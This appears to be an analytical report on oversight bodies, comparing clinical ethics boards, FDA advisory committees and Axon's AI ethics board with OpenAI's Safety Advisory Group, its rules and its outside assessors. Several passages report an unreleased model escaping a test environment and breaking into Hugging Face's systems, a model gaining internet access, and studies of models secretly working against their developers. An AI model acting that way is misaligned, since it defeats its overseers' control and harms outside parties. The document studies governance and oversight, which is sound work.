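Coast had commercial reasons to be quick. It sent the investigators a coupon for a free review worth $1,300, with the slogan "Coast through your next study". Its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, told Congress that the business was separate from the board, whose members were independent contractors and knew nothing about the company's income. But a year earlier the FDA had sent Coast a warning letter about a previous chief executive, who had assigned a fast-track review to someone with only a high school education. An FDA official said at the hearing the agency had also been concerned about a conflict of interest, because that chief executive had involved himself in the review process.

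Customers may also reward speed, so a thorough board could lose some of them. The investigators set up their own ethics board, with a three-legged dog named Trooper as its president, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent them a study involving invasive surgery, and five others enquired. A research coordinator said the attraction was the low price and quick turnaround.

However, the two boards that objected to the gel also depended on fees. Coast's mistakes resembled habits seen in the recorded meetings at university hospitals, where members relied on a primary reviewer and often commented on the consent form. The fee may have made such habits worse, but the test cannot separate its effect from that of ordinary carelessness.

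Coast's past record looks damning at first. It had reviewed 356 studies in five years and approved all of them, all but one unanimously, as a congressman reported in PharmaTimes' *IRB system flaws exposed at US Congressional hearing*. Dueber believed that Coast had turned some down but did not know how many. Yet the university boards that Stark observed also voted almost unanimously and rarely refused a study. One of the Canadian animal boards refused 0.6 per cent of its applications. A board with that refusal rate would still have a fair chance of refusing none of 356:

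0.994³⁵⁶ ≈ 0.12, or 12 per cent

A board's questions may therefore reveal more than its approval rate does. Coast asked for simpler wording, while the other two boards asked for evidence that the gel was safe.

### What three boards can prove

The one approval in the test proved that a company with no real product, researcher or safety data could get permission to experiment on people. An applicant who can choose among boards needs only one approval, so the two refusals would not have protected any patients.

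Three boards are too few to show how often this happens. Even in a random sample, one approval in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent (the exact 95 per cent confidence interval), and this sample was not random, because the investigators had looked for boards with light initial paperwork. They also tested no university boards, so the result cannot show that commercial boards are worse. Kutz told Congress that he did not know whether the cases were isolated or "the tip of the iceberg".

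Dueber denied that the decision was wrong and produced a toxicology report, written the day before the hearing, which concluded that the gel's ingredients were safe. GAO had not checked the other boards' medical objections. But Coast's members had approved the gel without asking for the evidence, so even if it was harmless, they were right only by luck.

The FDA reached a similar conclusion in April 2009, finding that Coast had failed to establish that the study's risks were as low as possible or reasonable given its benefits (*Questions and Answers on Coast IRB April 14, 2009 Warning Letter*). Coast agreed to review no new studies under FDA rules and to allow no new participants in its existing ones. Coast oversaw about 300 active studies, and the FDA had no specific knowledge that any of them lacked adequate protection. Coast closed soon afterwards (CenterWatch, *Coast IRB to Close in Wake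 of GAO Investigation*, 2009). In a statement quoted in ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials*, Coast admitted that it had been wrong to think its members' professional credentials protected the system.

### Industry ties on university boards

University board members don't depend on application fees, but many have ties to the companies whose drugs and devices they review. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues surveyed members at leading American medical schools and teaching hospitals in 2005 (published in 2006) and again in 2014. *Industry Relationships Among Academic Institutional Review Board Members* (Vogeli, Applebaum and colleagues, 2015) compares the answers.

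| Members who said that they | 2005 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Had a relationship with industry | 37.2% | 32.1% |
| Felt pressure from their institution or department to approve a study | 18.6% | 10.0% |
| Thought another member had not properly disclosed a financial tie | 10.8% | 6.7% |
| Always disclosed their relationships | 54.9% | 80.0% |

The fall in industry ties could be due to chance, but the fall in pressure is too large for that. The size of the improvement in disclosure is less certain. Its margins of error are wide, which suggests that only a few dozen members answered the question each time. The pressure figure is the most relevant to an AI company, because everyone on an internal committee works for the organisation that wants the approval. Even in 2014, one in ten university board members had felt such pressure.

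The share of members who voted despite a conflict of interest did not change. Chairs may not notice these votes. In a separate survey reported by the Harvard Gazette (2009), every chair who had recently dealt with a member's conflict said that no conflicted member had voted. But in the original survey of members, a third of those with a conflict admitted voting. The two surveys covered different people at different times, so both answers could be true. Campbell nevertheless concluded that many chairs had "no clue" about how their members behaved.

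Board members also have conflicts of interest that don't involve money from industry. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 chairs, administrators and members of American boards. Some members wanted to help the researchers they were reviewing, and others were competing with them. Klitzman also describes "indirect financial" conflicts, in which a decision would bring money to a member's colleagues or university rather than to the member. These conflicts are harder to police than those created by consulting fees, and members often decided for themselves whether to withdraw from a discussion.

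### The kind of tie matters

Surveys can show that ties exist but not whether they change decisions. The health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied that question in the FDA's drug advisory committees, whose votes and financial disclosures are public. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) covers 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. It compares members with ties to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, to those with no relevant ties.

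Pham-Kanter reports the results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of voting for the sponsor were twice as high for members with ties as for members without. The last column converts the ratios into percentages for a hypothetical drug that 60 per cent of members without ties would support.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Support for the imaginary drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
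| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (could be chance) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Someone whom several companies want to hire depends less on any one of them, so members with ties to several companies voted much like members with none. Those who had received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014).

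Bias may explain only part of the large effect for advisory boards. A company is likely to invite experts who already think well of its drug and would probably have voted for it anyway. Ties to industry may also go with expertise, as *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) points out, so a member with ties might support a drug because they understand it better.

*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes another paper, which argued that conflicts have little practical effect on the outcome of votes. This is compatible with Pham-Kanter's results, because only about 13 per cent of members at a typical meeting had a conflict. If eleven members vote independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance of a majority for yes is also 50 per cent. If one member has a tie to the sponsor that multiplies their odds of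 voting yes by 1.49, the chance of a majority rises to 52 per cent. If all eleven have such a tie, it rises to 75 per cent. Unconflicted members dilute the bias of the others on FDA committees, but a committee made up of a company's own employees has no unconflicted members.

Adding lay members does not guarantee a board's independence. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) report in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to scientists' ties to industry.

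### Axon's Taser drone

In spring 2022, Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, asked its AI ethics board of outside experts about a small pilot of a drone armed with a Taser. Police would use the drone only where it might save them from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, it also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need, and it began work on a public report.

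That May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras that could stream live video. Axon had not consulted the board about this plan, although it had promised to. Members who heard about it beforehand pleaded with the company to hold back. Four days after the announcement, nine board members resigned and explained why in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

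Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had not. That person must have objected to the new plan, or to the way Axon announced it, more than to the idea of testing an armed drone.

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that it was time to build the technology and start a public discussion of its ethics (Barrett, 2022, *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*). After the resignations, he said it was unfortunate that the members had left before the company could hear and address their technical questions. The board's chair, Barry Friedman, replied that Axon was at least a couple of years from having a product and had no need to jump "over the head of the board". Both statements appear in Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

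Friedman had the better argument about timing. A discussion of the ethics could have started with the board's report, and waiting a few weeks would have done little harm.

Axon paused the project as the members left, according to Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). The resignations probably contributed, but the plan had also drawn wide public criticism, and nobody can tell how much each mattered. Reilly's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* reports that the company later bought a maker of military drones, although that is not the same as reviving the plan for schools.

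Google announced an outside council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it early in April, before its first meeting, after employees protested against one of the members the company had chosen.

### Veto, public dissent and resignation

These bodies had very different ways to influence the organisations that depended on them or appointed them.

| Body | Main lever | How others could get round it | What happened |
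|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial ethics boards | Legal veto over a study | The applicant could try another board | Two boards objected to the gel; Coast approved it |
| FDA drug advisory committees | Public vote | The FDA could overrule the committee or not ask it | The FDA usually followed the vote |
| Axon's AI ethics board | Advice, public reports, resignation | Axon could announce a plan without asking | Nine members resigned and Axon paused the project |
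| Google's 2019 council | Advice | Google could dissolve it | It never met |

Coast had a veto, the strongest power in the table, and did not use it. A veto has little effect if members don't read the application or don't want to refuse it. But when members are willing to object, a veto is much harder to ignore than advice. A real company could not lawfully have tested the gel on anyone without a board's approval, whereas Axon could announce its drones over the objections of most of its board.

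One advantage of public dissent is that members can use it more than once. The FDA explains its decisions in public and usually agrees with its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that when they disagree, the agency is more likely than its advisers to favour approval. It also found that the agency consulted fewer committees over time between 2010 and 2021. Advisers who can speak publicly still need to be consulted. Axon's board lost its chance when the company skipped the consultation, and some product launches similarly bypassed a joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI.

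Resignation attracts attention, but each member can do it only once, and it ends the access that made the member useful. The members who left Axon's board had valued learning about products the company was still considering, because they could warn the public and lawmakers about them. After resigning, they could criticise Axon more freely but knew less about its plans.

### Why a salary differs from a fee

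A board that charges fees to many customers depends less on each one than an employee depends on an employer. If Coast's 300 active studies had all been worth the same, losing one would have cost it about 0.3 per cent of its business. A customer with dozens of studies would have had more influence, but still less than an employer has over someone who relies on it for their entire salary. Coast's customers also paid the business, which then paid the members, so no single applicant could promote or dismiss a member.

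Equity creates a conflict even if no manager ever applies pressure. Suppose a committee member owns $1 million of the company's shares, and postponing a launch would lower the share price by 2 per cent. A vote to postpone would cost the member $20,000. Suppose that releasing the model now also carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would halve the share price. The expected loss to the member from that risk is:

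0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $5,000

The member would be $15,000 better off on average if the company released the model. Equity does give employees a reason to avoid disasters that would hurt the company, and if the risk were high enough, the member would be better off without the release. But the calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else the disaster would affect, and the committee exists largely to protect them.

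A decision can also affect a member's career, though less directly. An employee who delays a launch may later need a promotion, a transfer or a reference from the people who wanted the launch. Klitzman's indirect conflicts apply too, since a delay could reduce the bonuses of the member's friends. These ties would matter even to a member who owned no shares. They differ from the deference of the Canadian lay members, who accepted scientists' judgments with no money at stake.

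The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to exclude the conflicted member from the vote. Ethics boards can do this because most of their members have no stake in a given study. At an AI company, every employee on the committee has a stake in every major launch, so the rule would leave nobody to vote.

### The case for insiders

Despite these ties, an internal committee usually learns more about a company's plans than outsiders do, and sooner. Its members may also change a design through private conversations, so public cases probably understate what insiders achieve.

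The fictitious gel partly supports this argument. All three boards accepted forged credentials because they knew the applicant only by email and fax. A company's own committee would know whether a colleague existed and could ask in person whether a test had taken place. But two boards of outsiders, with the same papers as Coast, saw that the gel was too risky. Inside knowledge would have helped Coast's members less than asking for the missing evidence.

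Early access helped at Axon. The board's members credit their advice with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and with the withdrawal of a tool for collecting data from social media. They are judging their own influence, but they name specific decisions, and the company could have denied their account. They also learned about the drone pilot before it began. Early access to information is the usual reason given for choosing insiders, but Axon gave it to board members who were not employees.

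Being outsiders probably made it easier to leave as well. A member with a main job elsewhere can resign without losing their salary, while an employee who resigns loses theirs and may also lose unvested shares. But outside advisers can be biased too. In Pham-Kanter's study, members of sponsors' advisory boards had the strongest tendency to vote for the sponsor. Axon's board shows that such advisers can vote against the company that appointed them, but one board is not enough to tell how often they do.

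An AI company could keep employees on its committee for their knowledge and add outside members who see the same files at the same time. It could pay the outsiders in cash instead of shares and choose people who also work with its competitors, as long as they can keep each company's secrets. Axon's broken promise to consult its board suggests that an AI company should also sign a contract with the outside members. The contract would forbid the company to announce or launch a product until they have given their written opinion, and would let them publish the opinion if the company goes ahead without it.

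## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group: one-year terms and a rotating chair

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, with no outside members, and the chief executive can launch a model without asking for its opinion. Even so, it has more detailed public rules than most review committees at AI companies. OpenAI published them in April 2025 in the Preparedness Framework.

### From test results to a recommendation

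The group reviews more than new flagship models. The framework also covers AI agents that only OpenAI's staff will use, if they are far more capable than earlier ones, and major changes to an existing model, such as letting customers retrain it. When it is unclear whether the rules apply to a model, the group decides. A review then goes through five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, since refusals would hide what it can do. For each test, OpenAI has chosen in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the group in a capabilities report.
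2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a safeguards report. This lists the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the risk that would remain.
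4. The group recommends release, asks for further tests of the safeguards, or calls for stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the recommendation.

The group has a lot of discretion over thresholds. Suppose OpenAI has chosen 60 per cent on a hacking test as its warning score, and a model scores 57. The rules would allow the group to conclude that the model has not crossed the threshold. They would also allow it to ask for a deep dive, because the framework treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, given that better tools might get more out of the model.

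Two instructions in the framework may make the group more lenient. The first is to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The second is to consider the risk that already exists because of other companies' models. Both are defensible, since leaders are more likely to accept a narrow request, and a model adds less danger if a rival already sells one like it. But a product team can also cite both when asking the group to go easier on its model.

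### The April 2025 rules

| Subject | Rule | What the framework leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints them | How many there are and what expertise they need |
| Terms | One year, renewable | How often leadership can renew them, and whether it must explain a refusal |
| Chair | Leadership appoints the chair and expects the role to rotate | How long a chair serves |
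| The group's decisions | The chair settles any that need settling | Whether members vote, and whether anyone records dissent |
| Release | Leadership decides, with or without the group | Whether it must publish the group's advice |
| Board of directors | May reverse a decision or require a different course | Which decisions it must examine |

Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a launch by refusing to finish its review. This limits the group more than making its advice non-binding would, because OpenAI's leaders don't have to hear its objections before they act.

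The chair also has a lot of power over the group's advice. If eight of nine members wanted to postpone a launch and the chair did not, the rules would let the chair decide what the group advises. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and its reasons, but the framework does not require it to record that eight members disagreed.

Two provisions partly make up for this. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information, so colleagues could find out that leadership had rejected the group's advice. The directors' Safety and Security Committee can also review decisions and demand reports. Its chair testified that it twice requested a delay, which suggests it has not always been passive.

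### What the August 2026 rewrite has changed

OpenAI announced the rewrite after an unreleased model escaped from a test environment in summer 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's announcement says the new version will bring together safeguards for training and release. The announcement does not mention the Safety Advisory Group.

The rules on membership and decisions appear to be unchanged since April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, still referred readers to the April 2025 text for how it decides on releases. In late September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new safety practices, and by early December there was no public sign of a replacement. When one is drafted, the group will review it and make a recommendation, but leadership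 will decide, even on changes to the group's own powers.

The delay matters because OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. The 2025 version says OpenAI should halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. AI Lab Watch's critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. The 2025 version was still in force when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical in September.

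OpenAI had kept many Astra tests and training jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules, and it had described new safeguards in its announcements. It may regard these rules and safeguards as the missing standard, but a committee can more easily hold a company to a standard that the company wrote before knowing which model would have to meet it.

### How selective reappointment would work

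With one-year terms, leadership can change the balance of opinion in the group without dismissing anyone. Suppose that the group has nine members, three of whom often dissent, and that leadership renews 40 per cent of the dissenters and 80 per cent of the others. The expected numbers who stay are:

dissenters: 3 × 0.4 = 1.2

others: 6 × 0.8 = 4.8

On average six members stay, and 1.2 of them are dissenters, so dissenters fall from 33 per cent of the group to 20 per cent of those who remain. Their share of the full group then depends on who fills the three empty seats.

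| Dissenters as a share of all nine members | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third of newcomers are dissenters | 33% | 24% | 20% | 17% |
| No newcomers are dissenters | 33% | 13% | 5% | 2% |

Even if leadership chose newcomers without regard to their opinions, the share of dissenters would keep falling until it reached about 14 per cent. If leadership also avoided appointing dissenters, they would almost disappear within three years.

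Nothing published shows that this has happened at OpenAI. The renewal rates in the example are invented, and the framework gives a good reason for renewals: they combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Dissenters might also leave for innocent reasons, such as taking a new job or returning to research.

Selective reappointment would be hard to detect, even for someone inside the company. Suppose that one of the three dissenters and five of the six others stay. If leadership had chosen the six at random, at most one dissenter would still remain in 19 of the 84 possible selections, or 23 per cent. Distinguishing a policy from chance would take several years of records, and by then most of the dissenters might have gone.

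A member who wants another term also has a reason to save objections for the most serious cases, and may do so even if leadership would never punish dissent. But a leader who wanted a more agreeable group could get one faster by replacing the chair, who settles the group's decisions and has no fixed term, than by waiting for members' terms to end.

### Launches that missed a joint safety board

OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had an earlier review body, the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later conceded that some had used an early version and that the board had not reviewed them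 beforehand. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was proud of its safety record.

The Wall Street Journal reported another case in 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the joint board had approved only one. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. After a law firm's review, OpenAI said in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

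The evidence for the Indian tests is stronger than for the other case, because Microsoft made an admission against its own interest. Neither case involved the Safety Advisory Group, which came later, but both are evidence that people under commercial pressure may skip a review they are supposed to wait for. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders could skip the group's review without breaking a rule.

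### The dispute over the preparedness team

The group works mainly from reports that other people write, so it also matters who prepares them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied the report and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

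The two sides largely agree about the new arrangement, in which senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, but they disagree about whether the preparedness team still exists. Constantin argues that no single team now sees all the risks. Jain presumably does, but one busy executive is not the same as a team whose job is to compare them. Specialists may also miss a danger that arises from a combination of abilities, such as a model that is good at both hacking and AI research. The Safety Advisory Group would then have to notice it from separate reports.

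### A letter from three dismissed researchers

On 8 October 2026 Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety Advisory Group and two other oversight bodies. They denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's working norms. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the testing organisation, during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, which he said senior staff supported. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email while she had access to an executive's inbox, and reported it within minutes.

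OpenAI, by contrast, said a "thorough investigation" had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company also said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a rule in good faith. The main disagreement is about how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that the company was developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the policies that applied at the time, with any secrets removed.

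In the letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to avoid building models whose reasoning people cannot monitor, and to explain how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also claimed that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. No one else vouches for this claim, and the researchers have an interest in the dispute. If they are right, the effect on the Safety Advisory Group could be serious whatever the reasons for the dismissals, because frightened staff may leave doubts out of the reports that the group reads, and its members would have no way of knowing.

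Under the framework, the group has no say over dismissals. It can recommend changes to how OpenAI manages risk, so it could take up the request for clearer rules, but it would have to persuade the same leadership that defended the dismissals.

### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

On 28 September, shortly before the dismissals became public, OpenAI released guidelines for safety cases, a programme that Wang had helped to lead. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigations of models that act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new generation of models may behave in ways that its developers did not foresee.

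A safety case could make the group's work easier because members can ask about each claim separately, which is harder to do with a long list of test scores. For example, a team might argue that a model cannot attack outside systems because it has no internet access and monitors would catch any attempt to gain it. But the format would not guarantee that the argument is honest or complete. The people who write it will often want the model approved, so someone else needs to look for missing claims.

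By November OpenAI also required one review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. Reviewers at the first stage can still influence the design, as Stanford's panel can. But both reviews would add to the Safety Advisory Group's workload if it had to do them.

### Outside assessors

In September Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover disclosure of conflicts of interest, publication, disputes, conversations with employees, and cooling-off periods, which usually restrict how soon people can move between an evaluator and the company it evaluates.

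Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains that the four do different kinds of work. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than independent assessment.

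Some of the sharpest criticism concerns access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to speak to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

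OpenAI has reasonable grounds for some limits. Slack messages may contain personal information or details that would help an attacker, and the company did not have to invite anyone in. But an approved list lets it influence which problems the assessors hear about. Engineers with awkward concerns may be the most useful people for the assessors to meet, but they are also the most likely to be put off by a rule that involves their employer.

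The other dispute is over publication. In October Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared findings might reveal trade secrets. The terms Apollo has described, as Mowshowitz quotes them, are a compromise. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

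Information from employees has less protection. If an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a test, Apollo can publish the claim only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is much better than silence, but readers may not learn what the engineer said.

Assessors may also be lenient with a company because they hope for future access to its models. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the conflict rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and cannot address an evaluator's hope of being invited back. His criticism is not about OpenAI's own protocols. A good cooling-off period could address recent jobs and job offers, but not the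 hope of future access. Even assessors who take no money from a company have a reason to stay on good terms with it if their reputations depend on seeing its newest models.

The Safety Advisory Group could use the assessors' findings, but the 2025 framework only says that the group *may* seek independent opinions. If OpenAI wanted outsiders to affect its decisions, it could require the group to respond to the assessors' findings in writing before making a recommendation.

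### The case for and against the design

The need for speed is probably OpenAI's best argument for letting leadership act alone. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after one gained limited internet access. Nobody would want a committee to delay such a pause by a week. For the same reason, OpenAI now expects staff to halt suspicious activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm.

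But the rule against filibusters also lets leadership release a model without hearing from the group, and a launch is seldom an emergency. The framework also has a fast track for urgent reviews. OpenAI could let leaders stop or restrict a model without the group but require them to hear its recommendation before a release. The company would lose little useful speed, since the chief executive could still reject the advice.

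Another advantage is clear accountability. OpenAI's framework makes the chief executive or a named delegate responsible for the decision, whereas members of a committee that decides by majority can blame each other for a bad result. However, the public can hold that person to account only if it knows what advice they received. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases but not to say whether the group recommended something else, so outsiders may be unable to tell a release the group unanimously supported from one it opposed.

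The case for fresh members is also strong, because a one-year term lets OpenAI replace someone whose technical knowledge is out of date without dismissing them. Evidence from inspectors and auditors gives some support to changing who examines a product team's work. But it supports planned changes, not letting the people whose decisions the group may oppose control each renewal.

OpenAI could keep the one-year terms and remove most of this risk by giving the directors' Safety and Security Committee the final say on renewals, although directors have their own ties to the company. Leadership could still propose names, since directors know less about which specialists the group needs, but it would have to give the committee a reason for dropping any member who was willing to stay. The same rule should apply to the chair, who should serve a fixed term. Otherwise, leadership could keep every dissenter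 and still choose who settles the group's decisions.
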